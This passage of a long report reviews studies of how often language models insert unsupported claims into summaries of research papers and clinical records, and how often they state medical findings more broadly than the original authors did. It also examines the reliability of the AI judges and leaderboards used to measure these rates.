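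The two judges nearly agree about ChatGPT's summaries, but GPT-4 raised almost twice as many flags as ChatGPT did on GPT-4's summaries. GPT-4's summaries may have contained subtle errors that ChatGPT missed, in which case the higher figure is closer to the truth. Or GPT-4 may have raised more false alarms on those summaries, perhaps because they made more elaborate claims. GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on HaluEval, which slightly favours the first explanation. An audit that reported precision separately for each model's summaries could have shown which explanation was right.

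Each judge flagged its own model's summaries more often than the other model's. This is surprising because language-model judges have a reputation for favouring their own output (self-preference). But flag counts alone can't establish a bias in either direction, since one model's summaries may be worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) both make this point, and compare a judge's scores with an independent standard of quality instead.

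In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that other models had selected from a shared pool, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. When the selections were labelled, the judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. The judge in the 2023 study was also not told which model wrote each claim, as its prompt attributed the claims to the cited papers. That may explain why it showed no sign of self-preference, but choosing story constraints is very different from summarising papers, and the small reverse effect could hardly account for a gap as large as 0.66.

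The Claude models are harder to compare with the others because only ChatGPT judged them, while GPT-4's headline rate comes from a different set of judges. The bottom row of the table gives a fairer comparison, and there both Claude models have well over twice as many flags as either OpenAI model. That gap is too large to be chance, though longer summaries could explain some of it. The adjusted Claude rates, 1.55 and 1.57, are much less reliable because the two-thirds factor comes from an audit of claims that GPT-4 had judged, and nobody measured the precision of ChatGPT's flags.

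For the same reason, the best-supported adjusted rates from the study use only the verdicts of GPT-4, the judge that George and Stuhlmüller audited. They don't report these rates, but applying the two-thirds rule to those verdicts gives 0.59 hallucinations per summary for ChatGPT and 1.03 for GPT-4.

### A slip in GPT-4's average

George and Stuhlmüller averaged the two judges' results to reduce such interactions, and these averages are the headline rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT's published rate of 0.93 is the mean of its two results, 0.89 and 0.97. GPT-4's two results, 1.55 and 0.84, have a mean of 1.195, but its published rate is 1.26, which is the mean of 1.55 and ChatGPT's 0.97.

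The share of summaries with a flag repeats the slip. The published 63.25% is the mean of 69.5% and 57%, and the 57% is again ChatGPT's. The correct row gives 58.75%. With the right figures, GPT-4's adjusted rate falls from 0.84 to 0.80. (The 0.84 in the appendix is a reported rate under one judge, and matches the published adjusted rate only by coincidence.)

One of the averages must be wrong, because both models' averages include the 0.97 and neither includes the 0.84. The appendix may have two labels swapped, in which case GPT-4's 1.26 would be right and ChatGPT's rate should be about 0.87 instead of 0.93. Either way, ChatGPT still has the lower average rate, and the error is small compared with the effect of the choice of judge.

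### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

The adjustment multiplies every model's rate by the same factor, so it keeps the order the judge produced. With GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT and GPT-4 would switch places only if the judge's precision differed greatly between their summaries. For example, if 80% of the flags on ChatGPT's summaries were correct, fewer than 46% of the flags on GPT-4's summaries would have to be correct.

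The size of the gap depends more on the method. Suppose again that each summary had ten cited sentences, and that the audited claims all came from GPT-4's summaries. If two-thirds of the 1.55 flags per summary were correct and the judge missed nothing, it raised 0.52 false alarms on about nine supported sentences, a specificity of 94.2%. If it was equally specific on ChatGPT's summaries, their true rate is (0.089 + 0.942 − 1) / 0.942, or about 3.3% of sentences. This is 0.33 hallucinations per summary, compared with 0.59 by the two-thirds rule. The same audit can therefore imply that GPT-4 hallucinated less than twice as often as ChatGPT or about three times as often, depending on whether the judge's precision or its specificity is assumed to be the same for both models.

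Both may differ, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can then fail. One test compared two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge was almost useless on Gemma's answers, with a denominator of 0.09, but considerably better on Qwen's, at 0.38. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

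Judges of hallucination have similar problems. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of them on human-labelled summaries and answers from up to six systems per collection. On summaries of interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but three underestimated every system's hallucination rate and two overestimated it. Across the collections with enough systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo got an average of 26% of the pairwise comparisons wrong, either reporting a significant difference where people found none or missing one that people found. It never ranked a significantly worse system above a better one, which gives some reason to trust the largest gaps in the 2023 study.

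Godbole and Jia also tried the sensitivity and specificity correction, using human labels for one system to correct the rates of the others. The average error fell from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points on answers to questions, but rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points on news summaries. The correction did worst when calibrated on the system with the fewest hallucinations. On the news summaries, the error then reached 65.6 points, because there were too few unsupported claims to estimate the judge's sensitivity. This problem should get worse as models improve, since a random sample of a good model's claims will contain hardly any hallucinations.

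Correcting a judge's verdicts works better with more labelled examples. Lee and colleagues used human votes on chatbot answers to rank six models, then checked how often a judge's results gave the same order over 100 random splits of the data. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never gave the full order, but its corrected verdicts did in 37% of splits. For GPT-4.1, a correction based on a tenth of the data lowered the figure from 86% to 46%. When 40% of the data was set aside for the correction, it raised GPT-4.1's figure from 61% to 75%. In one of their worked cases, a confidence interval less than ten points wide required about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

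The 2023 audit relied on about a hundred claims to cover two judges and four models. By the standard of this later work, each combination of judge and model would need its own sample of flagged and passed claims, and the people labelling the passed claims would need a way to find errors the judge had missed. The results could then be reported as corrected estimates with confidence intervals, as in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs. A model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of the incidents, but correcting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

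## How often do current models insert unsupported claims?

No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, the Claude 5 series and Gemini 4, on summaries of research papers. One leaderboard includes newer models but draws on many kinds of text. Several 2026 studies used scientific or medical text but tested models released between 2024 and early 2026. The results range from no errors in 75 answers to a clear fault in almost half of the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, appears near both ends of that range, so much of the difference must come from the tests rather than the models.

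### Vectara's leaderboard

The largest of these tests is Vectara's leaderboard, which gives each model about 7,700 articles and asks for a concise summary of each, no longer than a fifth of the article. The longest articles have 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), which is longer than most research papers. Science and medicine are two of the ten categories, and the others include law, finance and sport. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM, Vectara's classifier, flags. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and not to infer anything, whereas the usual definition of hallucination permits obvious inferences.

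Vectara launched this version in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, and Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Reasoning models, which work through a task in writing before they answer, did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, reached 13.6%.

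The only figures for late-2026 models are secondhand. In October, an aggregator site listed hallucination rates of about 6% to 12% for leading models, with GPT-6 Astra at 8.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.9% and Gemini 4 Argon at 12.1%. If the listing is accurate, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's about a year earlier.

With 7,700 articles, chance can move a rate near 10% by about 0.7 points either way, so the 1.2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is probably not due to chance. But errors by the judge, HHEM, could still explain it if HHEM wrongly flagged Claude's faithful summaries 1.5 points more often than GPT-6's. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that share of them. But those summaries may be plain and close to the text, and HHEM could be less reliable on more elaborate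 ones.

A model's hallucination rate can also be lower if it declines to summarise difficult articles, because Vectara excludes refusals from the calculation. Vectara therefore reports how many articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

The rates were much lower before Vectara changed the test. An August 2025 copy of the old leaderboard, held by the research software catalogue Ecosyste.ms (2025), lists five models with rates below 1%, the lowest at 0.6%. That test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The difference between 0.6% and 0.9% was therefore about three summaries. Vectara replaced the articles partly because the best models' scores had become so close.

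Longer articles raise the hallucination rate in part because their summaries are longer. The leading models on the old test wrote 60 to 90 words on average, while the new limit allows almost 5,000 words for the longest articles. Suppose each sentence a model writes has an independent 0.3% chance of containing an error. About 1.2% of its four-sentence summaries would contain an error, compared with 8.6% of its thirty-sentence summaries. Its hallucination rate would be about seven times as high for the longer summaries, even with the same error rate per sentence.

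Models also consistently hallucinated more on the articles Vectara classed as complex, which made up about half of the new set. Its example of a simple article is a first-person account of panic attacks, while its complex example, from a technical manual, explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up. Research papers are long and dense, so a model's overall rate on the leaderboard probably understates its rate on papers. Vectara also rewrote the prompt when it changed the articles, so the new articles may not explain the whole rise.

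Vectara sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending them, so high rates help its sales. It also used its own classifier to judge the old leaderboard, where one of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, placed fifth. The figures may still be sound, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the articles are private.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

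Vectara doesn't explain why reasoning models did worse. They may add their own inferences from the passage, which the prompt forbids. They may also write longer summaries, which gives them more chances to make errors. Vectara records the average length of each model's summaries, so it could test the second explanation by comparing models whose summaries are about the same length.

Another possibility is that weaker models copy more, since a copied sentence is rarely unsupported. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models write very short summaries of about 35,600 biomedical abstracts, then measured the share of words that did not appear in the abstract. It was 33% to 40% for the models and 46% for summaries by researchers. The models stayed closer to the text than the researchers did, but size made no consistent difference. The smallest model, gpt-oss, used almost as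 many new words as Llama 4, which used the most. Lyu and Ke didn't count hallucinations. They also turned off the reasoning mode of the three models that had one, so their results don't show whether reasoning leads a model to use more new words.

Reasoning models do well under FaithJudge, the judge whose prompt includes human labels for other summaries of the same passage. Its leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions about a text, and descriptions of data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for twelve models, most of which are now out of date.

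| Model | Hallucination rate under FaithJudge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 11.9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.5% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.7% |

Four of the six lowest rates under FaithJudge belong to reasoning models (the two Gemini models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), while Mistral Small, with only 24 billion parameters, came eleventh. DeepSeek-R1 came third, with a rate of roughly 10%. Its rate on Vectara's new leaderboard is only somewhat higher, but Vectara names it as an example of a reasoning model that did badly.

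The results for o3-mini show that a hallucination rate means little apart from the test that produced it. On Vectara's old leaderboard, o3-mini hallucinated in 0.8% of its summaries, one of the lowest rates. Its rate under FaithJudge is almost sixteen times as high, even though FaithJudge runs on o3-mini and so was judging the same model's work. Some of FaithJudge's test passages come from a collection built to be difficult, and FaithJudge may also catch errors that HHEM misses.

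The claim that reasoning causes hallucination in summaries therefore rests on one leaderboard with one judge. It could be true of long articles, which are rare in FaithJudge's tests, but this evidence is not a good reason to avoid reasoning models when choosing a model to summarise papers.

### Digests of full papers

*Sci-Surf* is closer to how researchers use these models. It describes a system that recommends new computer science papers and writes a blog-style digest of each, covering the motivation, method, figures, results and outlook. Its DeepSeek judge checked 1,000 digests and classified errors as critical if they substantially misrepresented the paper, or minor if they were problems such as imprecise wording or incomplete support.

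Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.22 critical and 0.76 minor errors per digest, so at most 22% of its digests contained a critical error. Two open Qwen models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, each averaged more than 2 critical errors and about 1.8 minor ones. The sevenfold difference in size between the Qwen models seems to have made little difference to error rates, far less than the choice between Gemini and Qwen.

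Gemini made about one error per digest in total, similar to the 2023 rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4. However, its seven-part digests are probably a good deal longer than those summaries, so its error rate per sentence may be much lower than GPT-4's was. This is a guess, because neither study gives the number of sentences.

The format of the paper also affected the count. Gemini made 0.22 critical errors per digest when given text extracted from a web page, with tables and equations marked, and 0.43 when given the PDF. *Sci-Surf* suggests that cleaner input helps a model stay accurate. But a model given the PDF can also use the images, while the judge received only the text. The judge might therefore have counted a correct detail as unsupported if it appeared only in a chart.

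These are the best available figures for full papers, but they depend on a judge that agreed only moderately with people. The people in that comparison rated each digest's overall faithfulness, so the average of 0.22 critical errors could be far off even if the judge usually ranks a good digest above a bad one.

### Summaries for clinicians and patients

The highest rate comes from *Faithful by Design*, which used records from ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry of clinical trials, rather than papers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 records in 150 to 200 words, once for each of three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. One person scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six dimensions, each from 1 (a clear fault) to 3 (complete faithfulness).

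The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. The next worst average was 2.29, for the accuracy of numbers, while the handling of statistical claims averaged 2.73. To average 1.55 on unsupported claims, at least 23 of the 51 summaries (45%) must have scored 1, even if all the others scored 2. A score of 1 meant that the annotator saw a clear unsupported claim. The three models had broadly similar scores.

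The set-up may explain part of this. Each record had seven fields, including a short description, the treatment names and the results. None was specifically for side effects, doses or patient admission criteria, although the study lists all three among the things a summary for healthcare providers should represent accurately. The prompt included instructions to note missing information and not to add any. But when a model has to write 150 words for a doctor from a record with so little detail, it has little to add except background knowledge and interpretation. A published paper would provide much more detail.

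With a single annotator, we also can't tell how many of the faults a second person would have agreed with. *Faithful by Design* cites a far lower figure from Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in a study of medical summaries and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. They classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that 1.47% rate, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. That is still a third of the lowest rate consistent with the scores for the trial summaries.

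Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, studied plain-language summaries of abstracts from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They checked whether the abstract supported each simplification, meaning a claim that restates something from the abstract in easier words. Other claims, which they treated as explanations, add background such as the meaning of a medical term, and they checked each of these against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical literature.

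The first two columns of figures show the share of simplifications that the abstract did not support. "Backstory" means the prompt included a first-person account of the reader's background and needs. The last column shows the share of explanations, generated without any information about the reader, that the PubMed passages did not confirm.

| Model | Unsupported simplifications, no reader information | Unsupported simplifications, with backstory | Unconfirmed explanations |
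|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 3.6% | 7.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 8.2% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7% | 7.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.1% | 13.6% | 40.4% |

Adding information about the reader to the prompt made every model less faithful and more than tripled GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported simplifications. A plainer list of the reader's characteristics raised GPT-5.2's rate less, to 4.8%. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, had the highest rate, 42.5%, when the prompt also included material about two similar readers and the abstracts they had read, perhaps because it confused those abstracts with the one it had to summarise.

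An unconfirmed explanation isn't necessarily false, because five passages may not mention the point. Personalised summaries also did worse on this test. When the prompt included a backstory, the share of GPT-5.2's explanations that failed rose from 35.8% to 51.2%.

GPT-5.2 judged all the claims, including its own, which could bias the results in its favor. Chan and colleagues validated its verdicts against those of three medical annotators, which reduces this concern, but a difference of a few points between GPT-5.2 and MedGemma is still weak evidence that one performs better.

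Readers may not notice the extra errors. In another part of the study, 50 people without medical training read three summaries written by experts and three that GPT-5.2 had adapted to questions they had asked. They rated the adapted summaries slightly more faithful to the abstract (4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.05) and understood them better on average. However, their ratings barely correlated with their comprehension scores, and some of the people whose scores fell most had read summaries that added speculation or led them away from the main findings.

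### Set questions about papers

The lowest rates come from a study in which the models answered set questions instead of writing summaries. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The models received each full paper with a long questionnaire, and three experts per paper answered many of the same questions.

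For 75 of the longer answers, the researchers took any information that the experts had not given and checked it against the paper. They found no invented or distorted information from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash made two such errors and GPT-5 Nano made seven, which came from four distinct mistakes, some of which it repeated. For instance, GPT-5 Nano misread a table of counts, stated that an experiment lacked controls when it had them, and called the supposed lack a critical flaw in the paper.

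Finding no errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%, by the usual rule of thumb. The answers concern only 24 papers on one subject, so the limit would be somewhat higher if errors cluster.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in the 75 answers, but both made mistakes elsewhere in the questionnaire. When the researchers asked whether each paper contradicted itself, GPT-5 reported eight contradictions. Six were real, including five that the human reader had missed, and two did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported three real contradictions and a false one, in which it stated that the numbers for a subgroup did not add up and then showed in the same answer that they did. A quarter of the contradictions that each model reported were therefore wrong.

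The count of zero also leaves out errors of judgement. The questionnaire included ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the paper but applied the criteria too generously. In a summary, the same leniency could produce a claim that the paper does not support.

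### Why the rates differ

GPT-5's hallucination rate exceeded 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, but the model made no errors in 75 answers about cancer papers. If one answer in ten had contained an error, the probability of 75 clean answers would be about 1 in 2,700, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

The task probably explains much of it. A set question tells the model what to look for, and the answer is often in one place in the paper. To write a free summary, a model has to choose findings from different places, shorten them and connect them, and it can add an unsupported link or drop a qualifier at each step. But some questions are riskier than others. All nine errors by the two smaller models were in answers about a study's methods or limitations, which require interpretation. The false contradictions came from a question that asks the model to find something that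 may not be there.

The length of the source also matters. In the full papers, GPT-5 found only one of the 13 contradictions that the human reader had identified. When the researchers gave it just the relevant passages, it found 12. They attribute its earlier failure to limits on how much text a model can handle at once. But selecting the passages also showed the model where to look, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of length. Even so, results on abstracts, such as those of Chan and colleagues, may be too favourable to apply to summaries of full papers.

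Models follow the source less closely when they write for a particular reader, as the results with backstories show. *Faithful by Design* also found a slight tendency for summaries written for patients to score worse on unsupported claims. A plain-language summary has to explain things that the paper doesn't, and those explanations must come from outside the paper.

Whether explanations count as hallucinations depends on the definition. Chan and colleagues put them in a separate category, so GPT-5.2's rate of 2.4% excludes them. The strict definition would count any explanation that isn't in the abstract. If a fifth of the claims in a summary were such explanations, the strict rate would be about 22%. The study of cancer papers was similarly lenient. It credited models with "paper-supported" additions, but one of its examples, that preserved tissue may contain degraded genetic material, combines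 the paper with general knowledge. A strict judge might have flagged some of these additions.

A low error rate per claim can also mean a high error rate per summary. At 2.4% per claim, a summary with fifteen claims would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, again if the errors were independent. GPT-5.2 looks far more faithful at 2.4% than GPT-5 on Vectara's leaderboard, but it might look worse if measured by the share of summaries with an error.

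Finally, the measured rate can depend heavily on the judge. The automatic classifier in *Faithful by Design* gave the sentences in the trial summaries an average support of only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, depending on the model. These averages are weak evidence of how often the models hallucinated, because the classifier's scores were unrelated to the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. The annotator found many such claims but gave fairly good scores on most other dimensions, which is hard to square with a literal reading of the averages, that the records supported hardly anything in the summaries.

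The table below collects the main results. The rows differ in task, unit and judge, so the models' faithfulness can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Task | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries of about 7,700 articles on ten subjects | Share of summaries flagged | HHEM | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Aggregator's listing of Vectara's leaderboard, October 2026 | Same, if the listing is accurate | Share of summaries flagged | HHEM | 8.7% (GPT-6 Astra), 9.9% (Claude Opus 5.5), 12.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
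| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | Summaries, answers and descriptions of data | Share of outputs flagged | FaithJudge | 6.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 20.7% (Qwen 2.5 72B) |
| *Sci-Surf* | Digests of full computer science papers | Errors per digest | DeepSeek reasoning model | 0.22 critical and 0.76 minor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *Faithful by Design* | Summaries of trial records for three audiences | Score from 1 (worst) to 3 | One person | Average of 1.55 for unsupported claims (three models together) |
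| Chan and colleagues | Plain-language summaries of medical abstracts, no reader information | Share of simplifications unsupported | GPT-5.2 | 2.4% (GPT-5.2) to 8.1% (Qwen3 4B) |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | Answers to set questions about full papers | Errors in 75 answers | Human evaluation | 0 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro), 2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 7 (GPT-5 Nano) |

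## Do models state a paper's findings more broadly than its authors did?

A summary can get every number right and still overstate a finding, for example by stating that a drug lowers blood pressure when a trial found only that it did so in 300 patients. George and Stuhlmüller manually identified such errors in 2023.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) was the first systematic test of whether models state findings more broadly than the original papers do. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, and found that several models broadened the conclusions of most of the medical abstracts they summarised. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates describe older models. The study also raises the question, for any model, of when broader wording becomes an unsupported claim.

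### Three kinds of broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee called a text "generalised" if its conclusions included at least one of three kinds of statement, and "restricted" if they included none.

The most common change was from a claim about particular people to a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category, such as "Children like sweets", that doesn't specify whether it applies to some, most or all members. One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the abstract's conclusion.

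A summary can also change a result from the past tense to the present. In one study, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense turns a result about the study's participants into a general claim about coffee.

A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation. One abstract described its findings as having "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote in its summary that government communicators should consider using more formal designs.

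Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four medical journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 100 from four general science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies, each with a matching summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new research for other specialists. Two people classified all the texts, and a third classified 100 of them. Their agreement was high, from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only the third person as not knowing who or what had written the summaries, so the other two may have known which texts came from a model.

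### Results on medical abstracts

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries had one. The columns are for a plain request, a request to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
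| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report ranges of 45–60% for ChatGPT-4o, 26–67% for DeepSeek, 69–73% for LLaMA 3.3 and −1% to 20% for the Claude models. The range for LLaMA 3.3 leaves out the step-by-step prompt, which gave 56%.

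These figures, which Peters and Chin-Yee call overall overgeneralisations, are net counts. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three, for a net count of 45. The 48 are "specific" overgeneralisations, in which the abstract restricted its conclusion and the summary generalised it. The net count can hide errors, because a model that broadened ten abstracts and narrowed ten others would score zero. The net and specific counts are close for the newer models, which rarely narrowed conclusions.

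Both counts understate how consistently some models broadened conclusions, because 20 abstracts were already generalised and only the other 80 could be broadened. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of those 80 (60%), and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 (89%).

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA is the clearest case because they ran both versions through an API at the same setting, and the excess rose from 31 to 69. GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o show the same pattern. But the trend is far from uniform, since ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 with the plain request.

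Older and newer models are also harder to compare because the researchers accessed them differently. They used the programming interface for most of the older models' summaries of abstracts, but the public chat websites for every newer model except LLaMA 3.3. A chat website can add hidden instructions and use undisclosed settings. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the websites and the interface at its usual setting, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could not test the newer models both ways.

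The Claude models' good reputation is based mainly on Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an excess of 20 and ChatGPT-4.5 an excess of 21, yet Peters and Chin-Yee count only ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that differed significantly from the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value was 0.047 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.064. But they had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis to allow for multiple tests. By that threshold, neither model differed significantly, and only five models did.

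### Odds ratios and the comparison with experts

Peters and Chin-Yee give many of their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the medical abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 20 to 80, or 0.25. For the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote from the plain request, they were 65 to 35, or 1.86. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 7.4, although the share of texts with a generalised conclusion only slightly more than tripled.

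For LLaMA 3.3, the share of medical texts with a generalised conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, a factor of about four and a half. The published odds ratio, adjusted for prompt and temperature, is 39. The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of shares grows as the share approaches 100%.

The same caution applies to the study's best-known figure. For the 100 clinical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 40% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, that ratio would mean about 76% of the models' summaries were too, which is less than twice the experts' share.

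That figure also combines very different results from 600 summaries, half of them from three runs of ChatGPT-4. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was 2.1 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, between 3.2 and 6.5 for the three runs of ChatGPT-4, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might have done worse.

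Journalists broaden findings too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with experts used only 600 summaries and included no Llama model.

### Asking for accuracy

When Peters and Chin-Yee told six models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90). Five of the models got worse, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

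The effect of asking for accuracy varied widely between models. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67, which can't be chance, and ChatGPT-4o's rose from 45 to 60, which probably isn't chance either. LLaMA 3.3's rose by only four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by seven, changes that chance could easily produce with 100 abstracts. So the evidence that asking for accuracy backfires is strong for one or two models but weak for models in general.

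Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they say that this is untested. The instruction may also have made the summaries longer. One broad sentence is enough for a summary to count as generalised, so longer summaries would be counted more often even if each sentence was no more likely to be broad.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, seemed to make generalised conclusions less common. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, so if half of the summaries had been generalised at 0.7, about 19% would be at 0. This result comes from 400 summaries made through the programming interface, but most people use a chat website, where they often can't change the temperature.

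Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports the researchers' advice to use Claude, set a low temperature where possible, and ask for results in the past tense. Their paper also suggests returning to older models such as GPT-3.5. That would be a poor choice now, because overgeneralizing is only one kind of error and the older models made many others.

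### Is a broader claim an unsupported one?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against the original text and did not assess whether the evidence justified a broader claim. A summary that went beyond the text therefore counted as an overgeneralisation even if the wider literature would support it. This standard matches the strict definition of a hallucination.

A harder problem is that the classification seems to depend almost entirely on tense, so the headline figures in effect count how often a model moved a paper's results into the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown by type of change for the four older models, in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of abstracts with a broadened conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This is expected, because a generic by definition has to be in the present tense.

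Some of those changes matter much more than others. A study of an operation on blocked leg arteries found that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary described the operation as "a safe and effective treatment option" with significant benefits for survival without amputation. That change could affect a doctor's decision. The change to the sentence about coffee probably wouldn't affect anyone's, but the two changes count equally.

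The present tense is also normal in many fields. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had generalised conclusions, compared with 20 of the medical ones. Subtracting the medical results from the totals gives the older models' results on these 100 abstracts. With the plain request, the excess was 3 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Claude 2 and LLaMA 2 made the conclusions slightly narrower on balance (−2 and −5). There was little room for an increase, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test the newer models on these abstracts. The large effects therefore come from medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense, so the models may partly have been rewriting medical prose in the usual style of science writing.

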